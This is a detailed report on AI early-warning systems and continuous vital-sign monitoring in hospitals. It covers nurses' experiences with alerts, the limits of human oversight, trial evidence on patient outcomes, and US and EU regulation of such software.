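Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was receiving an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. According to Scientific American, the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

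The alert may have been right about sepsis. The danger came from a protocol that required staff to act on the prediction, and from a colleague who treated that order as settled. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. But Hart's objection prevailed only after a doctor happened to hear it.

Remote monitoring staff can also put pressure on bedside nurses. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with care teams and that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously. Both accounts can be true, because nurses may have to check on the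 patient even when they are free to disagree with the alert.

Wells and Park (2026) describe a similar interruption in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of several real ones, is checking a patient when a virtual nurse, whose name and location she never learns, sends her to another room to help a patient at risk of falling. The scene reflects what nurses report but does not show how often it happens. Susan also cannot find anyone able to override the software that schedules her shifts, but that software does not monitor patients. Wells and Park write that nurses often get no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They cite a nurses' union survey and Scientific American's reporting for this, so they do not independently confirm the magazine's account.

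Beebe's hospital, UC Davis, tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe, who is also a union representative, asked for a formal discussion before the launch and felt that managers saw the nurses' questions as resistance to technology. Managers said the device could help detect bleeding strokes early. Beebe pointed out that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance or trouble waking the patient, none of which the sensor measures. If she is right, a nurse could not safely have taken the absence of an alert as reassurance that a patient was not having a stroke. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

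Such accounts come from nurses with complaints, and interview studies are more mixed. *Nurses’ experiences with inhospital continuous monitoring of vital signs in general wards*, a review of nine studies, reports that nurses felt more secure with continuous monitoring because it detected deterioration earlier, but that they had less contact with patients. Both findings would be expected if nurses were relying on the absence of alarms, though time spent on screens and equipment could also explain the reduced contact. Barry and colleagues' interviewees in the cardiothoracic unit wanted consistent accuracy and a say in the design before they would trust a model. Hagland (2026) reports that Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, also wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI.

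### The case for using these systems

Hospitals and developers argue that the alternative to an imperfect model is often a cruder rule. A nurse quoted by the University of California recalls when every emergency patient went through a labour-intensive sepsis protocol, with repeated fluids and checks. An AI model now helps staff rule out patients who are not seriously at risk and concentrate on the rest. This reduces the kind of automatic treatment that Hart objected to. But staff will watch the patients it rules out less closely, so the benefit depends on the model being right about them.

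Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, an early-warning system that draws on nurses' records. Nurses often notice a change in a patient's colour or a slight change in mental state before the vital signs change, and CONCERN is meant to alert the whole team to those concerns. In a trial, patients monitored with CONCERN were about 25% more likely to be moved to intensive care, which could mean that staff acted sooner on their concerns. But if nurses check a patient less because the CONCERN score is low, they write fewer notes, and the system has less data for its score.

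A central monitoring team can also help the nurses who complain about it. Its members have no bedside duties, so they can study a trend without interruption and discard an obvious artefact before it reaches the ward. Participants in the Ohio State study did much better with accurate predictions than without them, so a hospital that refused all such help would also miss patients.

### Reviewing trends without alarms

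The Dutch wards that dropped automatic alarms also avoided the problem of silence, because nurses looked at each patient's trends at set times, whether or not anything seemed wrong. Leenen and colleagues tested this on 56 surgical patients whose chest sensors recorded heart rate and breathing every minute. Nurses were to review the trends six times a day and doctors once, on morning rounds. Although nurses documented reviews in only 80.5% of shifts, staff recognised all 17 worrying trends in time.

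Seventeen successes out of 17 is encouraging but does not rule out a serious failure rate. If staff missed one worrying trend in six, they would still catch 17 in a row about 5% of the time. Six reviews a day are also about four hours apart, so a patient whose breathing slowed over an hour, like the woman in the invented morphine case, could come to harm before the next review.

The same group then ran a larger test, reported in *Process Evaluation of a Wireless Wearable Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring Intervention* (2023), on a surgical ward and a medical ward for six months each. It covered 358 patients and 6,142 nursing shifts. The main measure was response fidelity, meaning how often staff wrote reports and followed up worrying trends as the protocol prescribed. Dong and Yang report that overall fidelity was 70.7% and that it declined over time on the medical ward, where nurses saw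 limited added value.

This happened despite thorough training, daily coaching in the early months and regular feedback, which many hospitals would struggle to provide. Staff may have looked at the trend without recording it. But a review that depends on a nurse remembering to do it will lapse when she is busy or sees no point in it, and no alarm will sound in its place.

### Does a human in the loop make the system safe?

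Hospitals often respond to worries about a model by saying that a human makes the final decision. That person can correct an error only with enough time, independent information, authority and skill. If each were present in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four would be present in about 66%.

Mitchell's colleagues must answer every remote alert on top of their other work. The technicians are also short of time. One who watches 50 patients over a 12-hour shift has about 14 minutes for each, and an emergency with one patient takes up the time meant for several others.

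Hart could object because he could see the catheter, which gave him information independent of the model. Remote reviewers usually see the same sensor stream as the model. If an oximeter reads four points too high because a patient has dark skin, the model will rate the patient as safe, and a reviewer relying on the same reading will make the same mistake. Independent information is not enough, however, since the Ohio State participants had contrary evidence in front of them and still followed the prediction. Asking clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's output might help, as it may have done in the radiography experiment, but an urgent alert leaves little time for that.

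Clinicians' authority to override a model depends on more than a written policy. Participants in the trauma study feared that ignoring a recommendation could make colleagues distrust them or have legal consequences. One thought ignoring it would be hardest for junior doctors, who are also the most likely to be alone on a ward at night. With a usable override, the bedside nurse could postpone or decline a prescribed treatment and give a short reason afterwards, and a named doctor would settle any disagreement. Dong and Yang also recommend that hospitals specify who is responsible for responding to each alert, because nurses in several studies were unsure.

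Skill varies widely even within one unit. Barry and colleagues interviewed staff with between one month and 22 years of intensive-care experience, and a prediction that a senior nurse would question could look convincing to a new one. Long use of a model might also erode the skill needed to check it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that few studies raised this concern and that none had systematically followed clinicians over time to test it. If nurses examine fewer patients because the software seems to be monitoring them, they get less practice at recognising a subtle decline, which they will most need to do when the software fails.

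## Does continuous monitoring with automated alerts improve patients' outcomes?

When a ward adopts wearable monitoring, it can begin measuring patients continuously and alerting staff automatically, and it may also replace simple alert limits with a machine-learning model. Any one of these changes could help while the others add nothing.

The main trials test several components together, so a good result rarely shows which one caused it. To isolate the effect of continuous sensing, a trial would give two groups the same alerts, calculated from sensor readings in one group and from nurses' checks in the other. To isolate the effect of alerts, it would show staff everyone's readings but send alerts for only half the patients. To isolate the effect of machine learning, a hospital would compare a learned model with a simple score, with both set to alert the same team equally often.

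### What randomised trials on wards have found

Khanna and colleagues switched two surgical wards of about 25 beds between two kinds of monitoring, roughly every four weeks for a year from October 2020. All patients wore the wrist monitor and had manual checks every four hours. Under one kind of monitoring, staff could see the continuous readings and received alerts at fixed limits. Under the other, the team covered the wrist displays, switched off the nursing-station screens and disabled all alarms except those for extreme values, such as an oxygen saturation below 80%. The trial therefore tested visible readings and simple alerts together, without machine learning.

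The wards admitted 3,791 eligible adults, but the planned analysis covered only those at higher risk, meaning patients aged 65 or older, or 45 or older with a risk factor such as diabetes. After other exclusions, 798 patients remained.

| Outcome | Readings and alerts on (404 patients) | Readings hidden (394 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation below 90%, median over 48 hours | 71 min | 104 min |
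| Heart rate above 110, median over 48 hours | 66 min | 73 min |
| Mean blood pressure below 65, median over 48 hours | 0 min | 0 min |
| New oxygen therapy | 224 | 214 |
| Naloxone given | 37 | 55 |
| Rapid response call | 33 | 44 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 21 | 31 |
| Death in hospital | 4 | 7 |

Only the difference in oxygen saturation was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between the patients, those with alerts spent 14% less time with oxygen saturation below 90% (plausible range 5% to 22%). The adjustment is slightly odd because it included death and transfer to intensive care, which monitoring might itself affect. Both were rare, so this probably matters little.

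It is unclear how the alerts helped, since almost the same share of patients started oxygen in each group. Khanna and colleagues think nurses woke patients, repositioned them or told them to breathe deeply. That would fit the similar oxygen use, but the trial cannot confirm it because the nurses' records were too incomplete for the planned comparison of bedside care. Khanna and colleagues also acknowledge that half an hour less of low oxygen over two days may not matter to a patient.

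The counts of deaths, transfers and emergency calls all favour monitoring, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If monitoring cuts deaths by a third, from 1.8% to 1.2%, a trial would need about 6,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To confirm a fall in intensive-care transfers as large as the one in the table, a trial would need about 1,300 patients in each group, three times as many as this one had.

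The Danish WARD trial took a similar approach with 400 patients after major surgery. Mølgaard, Grønbæk and colleagues published the original report, *Continuous vital sign monitoring at the surgical ward*, in 2025. The registry entry, Veeva's *Continuous wireless monitoring of vital signs and automated alerts*, shows that both groups wore sensors, that staff could not see the control group's data, and that the trial excluded people with impaired cognition, who may be among the least able to call for help.

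Dong and Yang report that alerts did not significantly reduce the main measure, the total time patients spent with severely abnormal vital signs. Time with an oxygen saturation below 88% fell by an average of 47 minutes a day. Serious complications were somewhat less common with alerts, but the difference could be due to chance. The improvement in oxygen saturation matches the American result, but it is one component of a main measure that showed no clear effect.

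Khanna and colleagues suggest that the Danish reduction was larger than theirs because the Danish system used artificial intelligence and had a better phone display. A simpler explanation may be that the Danish figure is an average, which a few patients with very long episodes can pull up, while the American one compares medians. Dong and Yang also describe the Danish alerts as limits derived from NEWS combined with minimum durations, which sounds much closer to a set of rules than to a learned model.

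In 28% of cases in the Danish alert group, nurses documented neither acknowledging an alert nor responding to it, though some may have acted without recording it. Even if none did, missed responses alone would not explain the trial's result. If responding helps every patient equally, losing 28% of the responses removes only 28% of the benefit. So either the responses that did happen achieved little on most measures, or 400 patients were too few to show their effect.

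*Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* reports on a Dutch trial in which wards switched from usual care to continuous monitoring at randomly assigned times. With monitoring, nurses calculated a full warning score when they received an alert. Three months after surgery, 39.1% of the 230 monitored patients had a new disability, compared with 43.7% of the 517 patients who received usual care.

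COVID-19 restrictions stopped the trial at 57% of its planned size, and the team reported no statistical tests. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a range from 12 percentage points fewer disabled patients with monitoring to 3 points more. The true uncertainty is greater because all 230 monitored patients came from one hospital. Differences between the two hospitals, or between earlier and later months of the pandemic, could produce a 4.6-point gap even if the sensors had no effect.

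Pooled trial results are also inconclusive. Syan and colleagues quote a meta-analysis of randomised trials of continuous ward monitoring that found odds ratios of 0.95 for death, 0.71 for major complications and 0.82 for admission to higher-level care. The odds of an event are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who do not, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference between groups. All three ratios favour monitoring, but none is statistically significant. The trials used different sensors, alert limits and definitions of a complication, so the pooled ratios do not describe any particular system.

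### Do fewer abnormal minutes mean fewer complications?

Trials measure how many minutes patients spend with abnormal vital signs because such minutes are common and deaths are rare. This measure is useful only if reducing those minutes also reduces harm. In *Continuous monitoring of vital sign abnormalities*, Haahr-Raunkjaer, Mølgaard and colleagues followed 500 patients after major surgery. Abnormal vital signs lasted 272 minutes in patients who had a serious adverse event and 259 minutes in those who did not, and total duration was not significantly linked to later events. Guldager and colleagues' study of uncomplicated recoveries, described earlier, is consistent with this finding.

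Very long or very deep episodes of low oxygen may still be dangerous, but 33 fewer minutes cannot be converted into a number of complications avoided.

Another Danish study, *Time to detection of serious adverse events* (2025), found that the first severe deviation in a vital sign came a median of 42.8 hours before a serious event, whereas clinicians first suspected trouble 13 minutes before. But most patients have some severe deviation soon after surgery, including most of those who recover smoothly, so the result does not show that sensors give almost two days' warning. A patient whose wound becomes infected on the third day will usually have had a severe deviation on the first, whether or not the two are connected.

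At least one newer trial has the same problem. Clinical Trials Finder lists a Hamburg trial of 264 surgical patients, recruiting since February 2026, that again uses the duration of abnormal vital signs as its main measure.

The London trial measures the time from a deterioration to the staff's response, which is closer to the weak part of the pathway. Syan and colleagues hope to cut it from 154 minutes, the average in a pilot study, to 60. They finished recruiting 200 patients in December 2025, but expect only about 30 to have a deterioration that counts towards this result. Their definition of a response also favours the alerts, because it includes acknowledging an alarm in the nursing log, which can happen only in the group that has alarms. Monitoring could therefore shorten the measured response time without any patient getting treatment sooner. The team will also report the separate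 times to oxygen, fluids and antibiotics, which should be more informative.

### Why observational studies show bigger effects

The hospital that ran the North Carolina trial has also compared patients who happened to get continuous monitoring with patients who did not. Rowland, Saha and colleagues (2025) studied 7,971 medical patients admitted in 2018 and 2019 in *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards*. They matched 1,329 continuously monitored patients with 1,854 others on age, sex, other illnesses, time of admission and several further characteristics. The odds of death or admission to intensive care were 2.79 times as high for patients checked intermittently as for those monitored continuously.

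Almost all of that came from intensive care, which admitted 1.9% of the continuously monitored patients and 5.7% of the rest. Five of the continuously monitored patients died, as did 17 of the rest, but after matching, the difference in deaths could be due to chance. In the randomised trial, which used the same wrist monitor, the corresponding transfer rates were 5.2% and 7.9%, an odds ratio of about 1.6. Surgical and medical patients differ, so the two ratios need not match. But there are good reasons to think 2.79 is too high.

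Patients needed at least 12 hours of monitoring to enter the continuous group. A patient who went to intensive care after six hours could not qualify, while a similar patient on an ordinary ward could still be counted in the intermittent group. If 40 of the 106 intensive-care admissions in the intermittent group had happened in the first 12 hours, excluding those patients would lower the group's rate from 5.7% to 3.6% and remove more than half of the gap between the groups.

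The other main reason is that the team could not match patients on why they were in hospital, because the recorded diagnoses were unreliable. Rowland and colleagues argue that this matters little, since patients went wherever a bed was free. They also calculate that a hidden difference could explain the result only if it raised both the chance of intermittent monitoring and the chance of a bad outcome about 2.7 times. The diagnosis could easily raise the chance of a bad outcome that much, because pneumonia with failing lungs is far more dangerous than a skin infection. Whether it could also have raised the chance of intermittent monitoring that much depends on how strictly staff ignored it when they assigned beds.

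Some of the evidence supports the team's interpretation. The continuously monitored patients had slightly higher early warning scores, so they were not obviously healthier. Rapid response calls were about equally common in both groups. The team takes this as a sign that calls came earlier on the monitored wards and prevented transfers, but it is equally consistent with the alerts changing nothing and the patients on the other wards having more serious diagnoses.

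Such estimates can also change after publication. Dong and Yang give an odds ratio of 3.42 for an earlier study of surgical patients by the same group, but Rowland and colleagues now describe that result as "nearly 2 times" and cite a published correction.

Studies that compare a ward before and after it adopts monitoring have a different weakness, because hospitals rarely introduce sensors without making other changes. In one study that Dong and Yang reviewed, complications fell from 22% to 5.9%, but the hospital had also educated its nurses, coached them daily and provided round-the-clock support in the early months. Nurses who have just had weeks of teaching about deterioration may well spot it sooner even without sensors. A fall of almost three-quarters is also hard to attribute to monitoring, which can stop a complication from getting worse but usually cannot detect it before it begins.

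If a ward improves because coaching and sensors work together, the patients still benefit. But a hospital that bought the sensors and skipped the coaching would be wrong to expect the published result.

### Models that call a response team

Some of the strongest results for patients come from systems with no wearable sensors. The largest randomised trial compared hospital units that had CONCERN, the machine-learning warning system described earlier that analyses what nurses write in the record, with units that did not. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 units and about 60,000 admissions in two US health systems. In-hospital deaths were 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients on units with the system also went home sooner.

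The CONCERN trial is the best evidence that a warning from a machine-learning model can save lives. But it provides little evidence about sensor streams, because CONCERN uses information from nurses who have already looked at the patient. The trial also didn't compare CONCERN with a simple score, so some of the benefit could come from giving the whole team any credible reason to pay attention.

Nahass and colleagues studied a system that calls for help automatically instead of leaving the decision to ward staff. *NEJM AI* published their results in July 2026, and Perry (2026) reported them in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. Eleven New Jersey hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. When a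 score reaches 60, the software notifies the rapid response team. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, the hospitals chose to alert this team rather than the bedside nurse or the patient's own doctor.

The index is recalculated every 15 minutes, but it uses charted vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, so it is less continuous than it sounds. If nurses take vital signs every four hours, 15 of every 16 calculations reuse the previous readings, although a new blood result can still change the score.

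Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterward. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjusting for how ill the patients were and by 18% after, so part of the improvement came from the later patients being less ill to begin with. The adjustment may not have removed all of that difference.

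An 18% fall in the odds would take mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. There were also about 12 more stays with a team call per 100 patients. If those extra calls accounted for the whole fall in mortality, about one in four saved a life, which seems too many for a team that mostly assesses patients and adjusts their treatment. Earlier calls for patients who would have got one anyway probably account for some of the effect. Staff education, or a fall in deaths that was already under way, may also have contributed. The mix of patients could have changed too, if nurses became more alert and charted more often, so that more mild cases crossed the threshold.

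Stephen O'Mahony, one of the researchers, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm", not to the software alone. That fits the earlier evidence that this index ranks patients slightly less well than NEWS. A mediocre model may be enough if its alerts reliably bring a skilled team to the bed. The study did not test whether NEWS would have done as well if it had triggered the same automatic call.

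A Stanford study of the same index found a large effect. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covered 9,938 patients on four medical units, where an alert prompted the nurse and doctor to assess the patient together. The study compared patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients are nearly identical, so any jump in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. The alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in a combined measure of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. This estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, not to those who were clearly well or dying.

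That study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey programme was supposed to work by prompting more calls. Neither choice is wrong. At Stanford, a nurse and doctor who dealt with a problem early would not need the team. But calls can also fall because staff miss problems, so a hospital cannot tell from the number of calls whether its patients are safer.

One Korean result deserves much less weight. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports that cardiac arrests fell from 2.07% to 1.06% with a model's alerts. All 2,906 patients compared had set off an alert, and the study grouped them by whether staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours. The percentages work out to about 31 arrests among 1,497 patients with no such response and 15 among 1,409 with one. Anyone whose heart stopped before staff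 could respond would be counted in the no-response group. If that happened to eight people, excluding them would lower that group's rate to about 1.5% and remove half the apparent benefit.

A randomised trial should give a better answer. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, a protocol published in October 2026, describes a multi-hospital trial that introduces a cardiac-arrest prediction model in stages, in random order. One reason for caution about the result is a Cochrane review, cited in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, that found no consistent benefit to patients from combining early warning scores with response teams.

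### Monitoring at home

Patients at home have no nurse nearby, so the value of an alert depends even more on who receives it. The clearest benefit is in heart failure. In *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure* (2018), Koehler and colleagues randomly assigned 1,571 German patients to remote monitoring or usual care for up to a year. The monitored patients sent in their weight, blood pressure, ECG and oxygen saturation every day, and doctors and nurses at a centre staffed around the clock could change their treatment. The death rate was 7.9 per 100 patients per year with monitoring, compared with 11.3 with usual care.

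Monitoring after surgery had less effect in PVC-RAM-1, a randomized trial of 905 Canadian patients going home after unplanned operations (McGillion and colleagues, 2021). Patients with remote monitoring and video contact with nurses spent an average of 29.7 of the next 31 days alive and at home, compared with 29.5 for the others. Because the others were already so close to 31 days, this measure left little room for improvement.

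Both trials used measurements that patients took at set times, not a continuous sensor stream. They support a well-staffed remote service, but they do not show whether a patch that measures all day would add any benefit. The home study of 526 patients described earlier used continuous sensors, but it tested how well the alerts identified trouble and had no group without monitoring.

### Where the benefit is lost

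Sensors find many episodes of low oxygen that routine checks miss, so detection is not the main bottleneck. Part of the benefit is lost after the alert, when staff need to respond. The Danish nurses left more than a quarter of cases without a documented response, and in North Carolina nobody could reconstruct what the nurses did. The programmes with the largest effects on patients had focused on this step, by calling a team automatically or by giving nurses and doctors a shared routine, but their designs differ too much to prove that this explains the larger effects.

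More of the potential benefit is lost when nurses respond promptly but correct a reading that was never going to harm the patient. Fixing this requires alerts for changes that predict harm and that treatment can reverse, such as slow breathing after morphine, rather than faster responses. In the North Carolina trial, naloxone use fell from 55 patients to 37, which suggests that nurses may have caught some of these cases before the patients needed the drug, but the fall could also be chance.

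A trial recruiting in Saudi Arabia in 2026 has a target of 13,160 patients, more than 16 times as many as the North Carolina analysis. Split evenly, that is 6,580 in each group, just above the 6,400 needed to detect a one-third cut in deaths if mortality resembles North Carolina's. Groups of that size would also be enough to detect a fall in intensive-care transfers from 8% to about 6.7%. If the trial assigns whole wards instead of individuals, these estimates overstate what it could detect, because patients on one ward share the same staff and care routines. With 100 patients per ward, even a slight tendency for their outcomes to match (a correlation of 0.01) would halve the effective sample size.

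A trial of that size could show whether a complete monitoring programme keeps more patients alive or out of intensive care, which none of the sensor trials so far could do. It could separate the effect of the sensors from that of the alerts, or the effect of a model from that of simple limits, only if some groups received one without the other. If the trial finds no benefit, researchers will need records of when each alert arrived, when someone reached the patient and what treatment followed to distinguish alerts that nobody answered from those that staff answered promptly to no effect.

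## What must makers and hospitals check before and after a system goes into use?

A company can usually sell monitoring software in the United States without running a trial like those in the last section. The FDA asks whether the product performs like one already on sale, not whether patients do better with it. European device law requires more clinical evidence, but the European Union's AI rules for medical devices do not apply until August 2028. Much of the checking therefore falls to hospitals, and most of the guidance they get is voluntary.

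### When US law treats monitoring software as a device

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify for this exclusion, the software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
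2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that analyses a sensor stream fails the first criterion. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The agency accepts that the two lie on a continuum and gives examples to show how it separates them.

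| Software | Device? | The FDA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a lung patient's average daily steps to list follow-up options | No, if it explains its basis | Not urgent, and the clinician can check the reasoning |
| Uses daily heart rate and oxygen readings to predict a heart failure admission | Yes | Specific output, urgent decision |
| Uses information in the patient's record to send a sepsis alert | Yes | Specific output, urgent decision |
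| Uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to send a deterioration alert | Yes | Fails all four criteria |

A deterioration model can be a device even if it never receives data directly from a sensor, because the hourly readings in the last row can come from the hospital's electronic record. The software in the sepsis example counts as a device even if it doesn't analyse a pattern. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check how the software reached its recommendation. Software that advises patients or their carers also counts as a device, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals.

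The FDA revised this guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that Congress had not written into the law. The new version is more lenient in places. For instance, the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. This does little for makers of ward alerts, because the agency still intends to regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation.

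Guidance does not bind the courts or the makers, so a company can still argue that its product fits the exclusion. People also disagree about how to regulate models that hospitals build for themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

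Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also revised on January 6, a consumer watch that estimates blood pressure or oxygen saturation with light can be exempt from device rules if its maker intends it only for wellness. Values that resemble clinical ones need validation, which can come from the maker's own testing. The watch may prompt the wearer to see a professional, but it may not name a disease, label a reading abnormal or send continuing alerts to manage a condition.

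The exemption depends on what the maker claims, so two companies could sell the same optical sensor under different rules. It does not cover products intended for clinical monitoring or alerting. If a hospital gave patients wellness watches to wear after surgery, it would rely on readings the FDA had never reviewed for that purpose. The FDA also states that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

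### What clearance does and does not prove

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came to market through the 510(k) route, for moderate-risk products. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, in intended use, technology and test performance.

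Suppose a company wants to sell a new chest patch that measures heart rate and breathing. It picks an older patch for comparison, tests both against a reference monitor and shows that the errors are similar. This is useful evidence about the sensor, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many alerts its nurses will get, whether they will answer them, or whether fewer patients will die. If the older patch never helped anyone, the new one could pass this comparison without helping anyone either.

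A novel device of low or moderate risk can instead go through the De Novo process, while a high-risk device needs premarket approval, for which the maker must develop clinical evidence. The FDA could in principle require more evidence for monitoring software by treating it as high-risk. But a large trial for every new patch would delay improvements and favour big companies, so there is a reasonable case for clearing sensors on accuracy and requiring trials only for claims about patients' outcomes.

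Software changes after clearance, which fits poorly with a system designed to review a product once. A significant change generally needs a new submission. Since 2022, the law has let makers include a predetermined change control plan in a submission, setting out the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a maker can then make a covered change without a new application.

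In a hypothetical plan, a maker might promise to retrain its deterioration model once a year, test each version on the same 50,000 hospital stays, and release it only if sensitivity stays above 55% and specificity above 94%. Extending the model to children would fall outside the plan. The maker would not need to test the new version at every hospital that uses it. A retrained model can give the same patients different scores, so a hospital that keeps its old threshold may get twice or half as many alerts. The hospital therefore needs to know when the version changes, even though the plan means the maker does not have to file a new application.

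Less is settled about checks after release. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, including monitoring them in use. Taylor reported in October 2026 that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the coming year. MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who runs the FDA's device centre, has said makers must train their algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should also validate them in those patients. The patients on a particular ward may still differ from the intended ones.

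In the United States, makers must tell the FDA, generally within 30 days, about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report a device-related death to the FDA and the maker, and a serious injury to the maker, within ten working days. They do not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, although a near miss is often the best warning of a silent failure.

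These rules work best for faults that staff can see, such as a monitor catching fire. When a model gives a dying patient a low risk score, staff may attribute the deterioration to the illness and never suspect the software. Even if they do suspect it, they cannot tell from one miss whether the model is malfunctioning, because a model with a sensitivity of 60% misses 40% of deteriorations even when it works as described. A fall in sensitivity from 60% to 40% could therefore harm many patients without anyone reporting it.

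Congress required the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after deployment, and the agency asked for public comments on how to measure their performance in use. According to the Congressional Research Service, others think the existing powers are flexible enough. Even if they are right about the law, someone still has to count how often a model is right, because reports of harm cannot replace that count.

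Makers who sell internet-capable devices must already plan how to find and fix security weaknesses after sale. Nabi, Staynings and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems*, point out that the newer rules do not apply to the millions of older devices still in use. They treat security as a shared job, in which the hospital installs the fixes and separates its devices from the rest of its network. A hospital has much less control in a patient's home, where the readings may pass through a cheap router that nobody has updated for years.

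### Two laws in Europe, one of them delayed

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to monitoring software. It puts most software that monitors the body's processes in class IIa, but software that tracks vital signs goes in class IIb if changes in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger. Ward deterioration alerts would usually fall in class IIb. For both classes, an independent company called a notified body must assess the maker's work before sale. The maker must also evaluate clinical evidence, monitor the product in use and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died.

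The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These are generally AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of one, and that device law requires a notified body to assess. Their makers will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records, design for human oversight and test for accuracy and security.

These duties were to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those embedded in products. "Stand-alone" here refers to uses that the act lists separately, such as emergency triage. A deterioration model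 sold purely as software is still a medical device, so the 2028 date should apply to it.

Makers wanted a bigger change. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices out of most of the AI Act's direct reach, but the Council and the Parliament agreed in May 2026 to leave them in, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz explains. The trade association MedTech Europe objects that its members will face parallel requirements under two laws. *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, is more reassuring. It says that a single assessment will cover both laws, and that the AI requirements would have moved into device law if the Commission's proposal had passed. But it also warns that notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act, which could delay the assessments.

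The amended act partly addresses duplication by letting the Commission limit an AI Act duty where a matching duty in device law already protects patients equally well. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, the Commission has until August 2, 2027, to adopt the detailed rules. Until then, makers cannot be sure which duties they will have to meet twice.

The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", which matters for the alarm filters described earlier. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a system does not perform a safety function if it is meant solely for user assistance, convenience or efficiency. This wording gives makers a reason to argue that a filter inside a bedside monitor only reduces noise for nurses. That argument would be weak, since the filter also determines whether nurses hear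 the alarm in a real emergency.

Hospitals are "deployers" under the act. From August 2028 they will have to follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and make sure that any input data they control suit the system's purpose. They will also have to monitor how the system works, suspend it and tell the maker if it appears dangerous, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Since July 2026, makers and hospitals have already had a lighter duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The original act required them to ensure a sufficient level of it.

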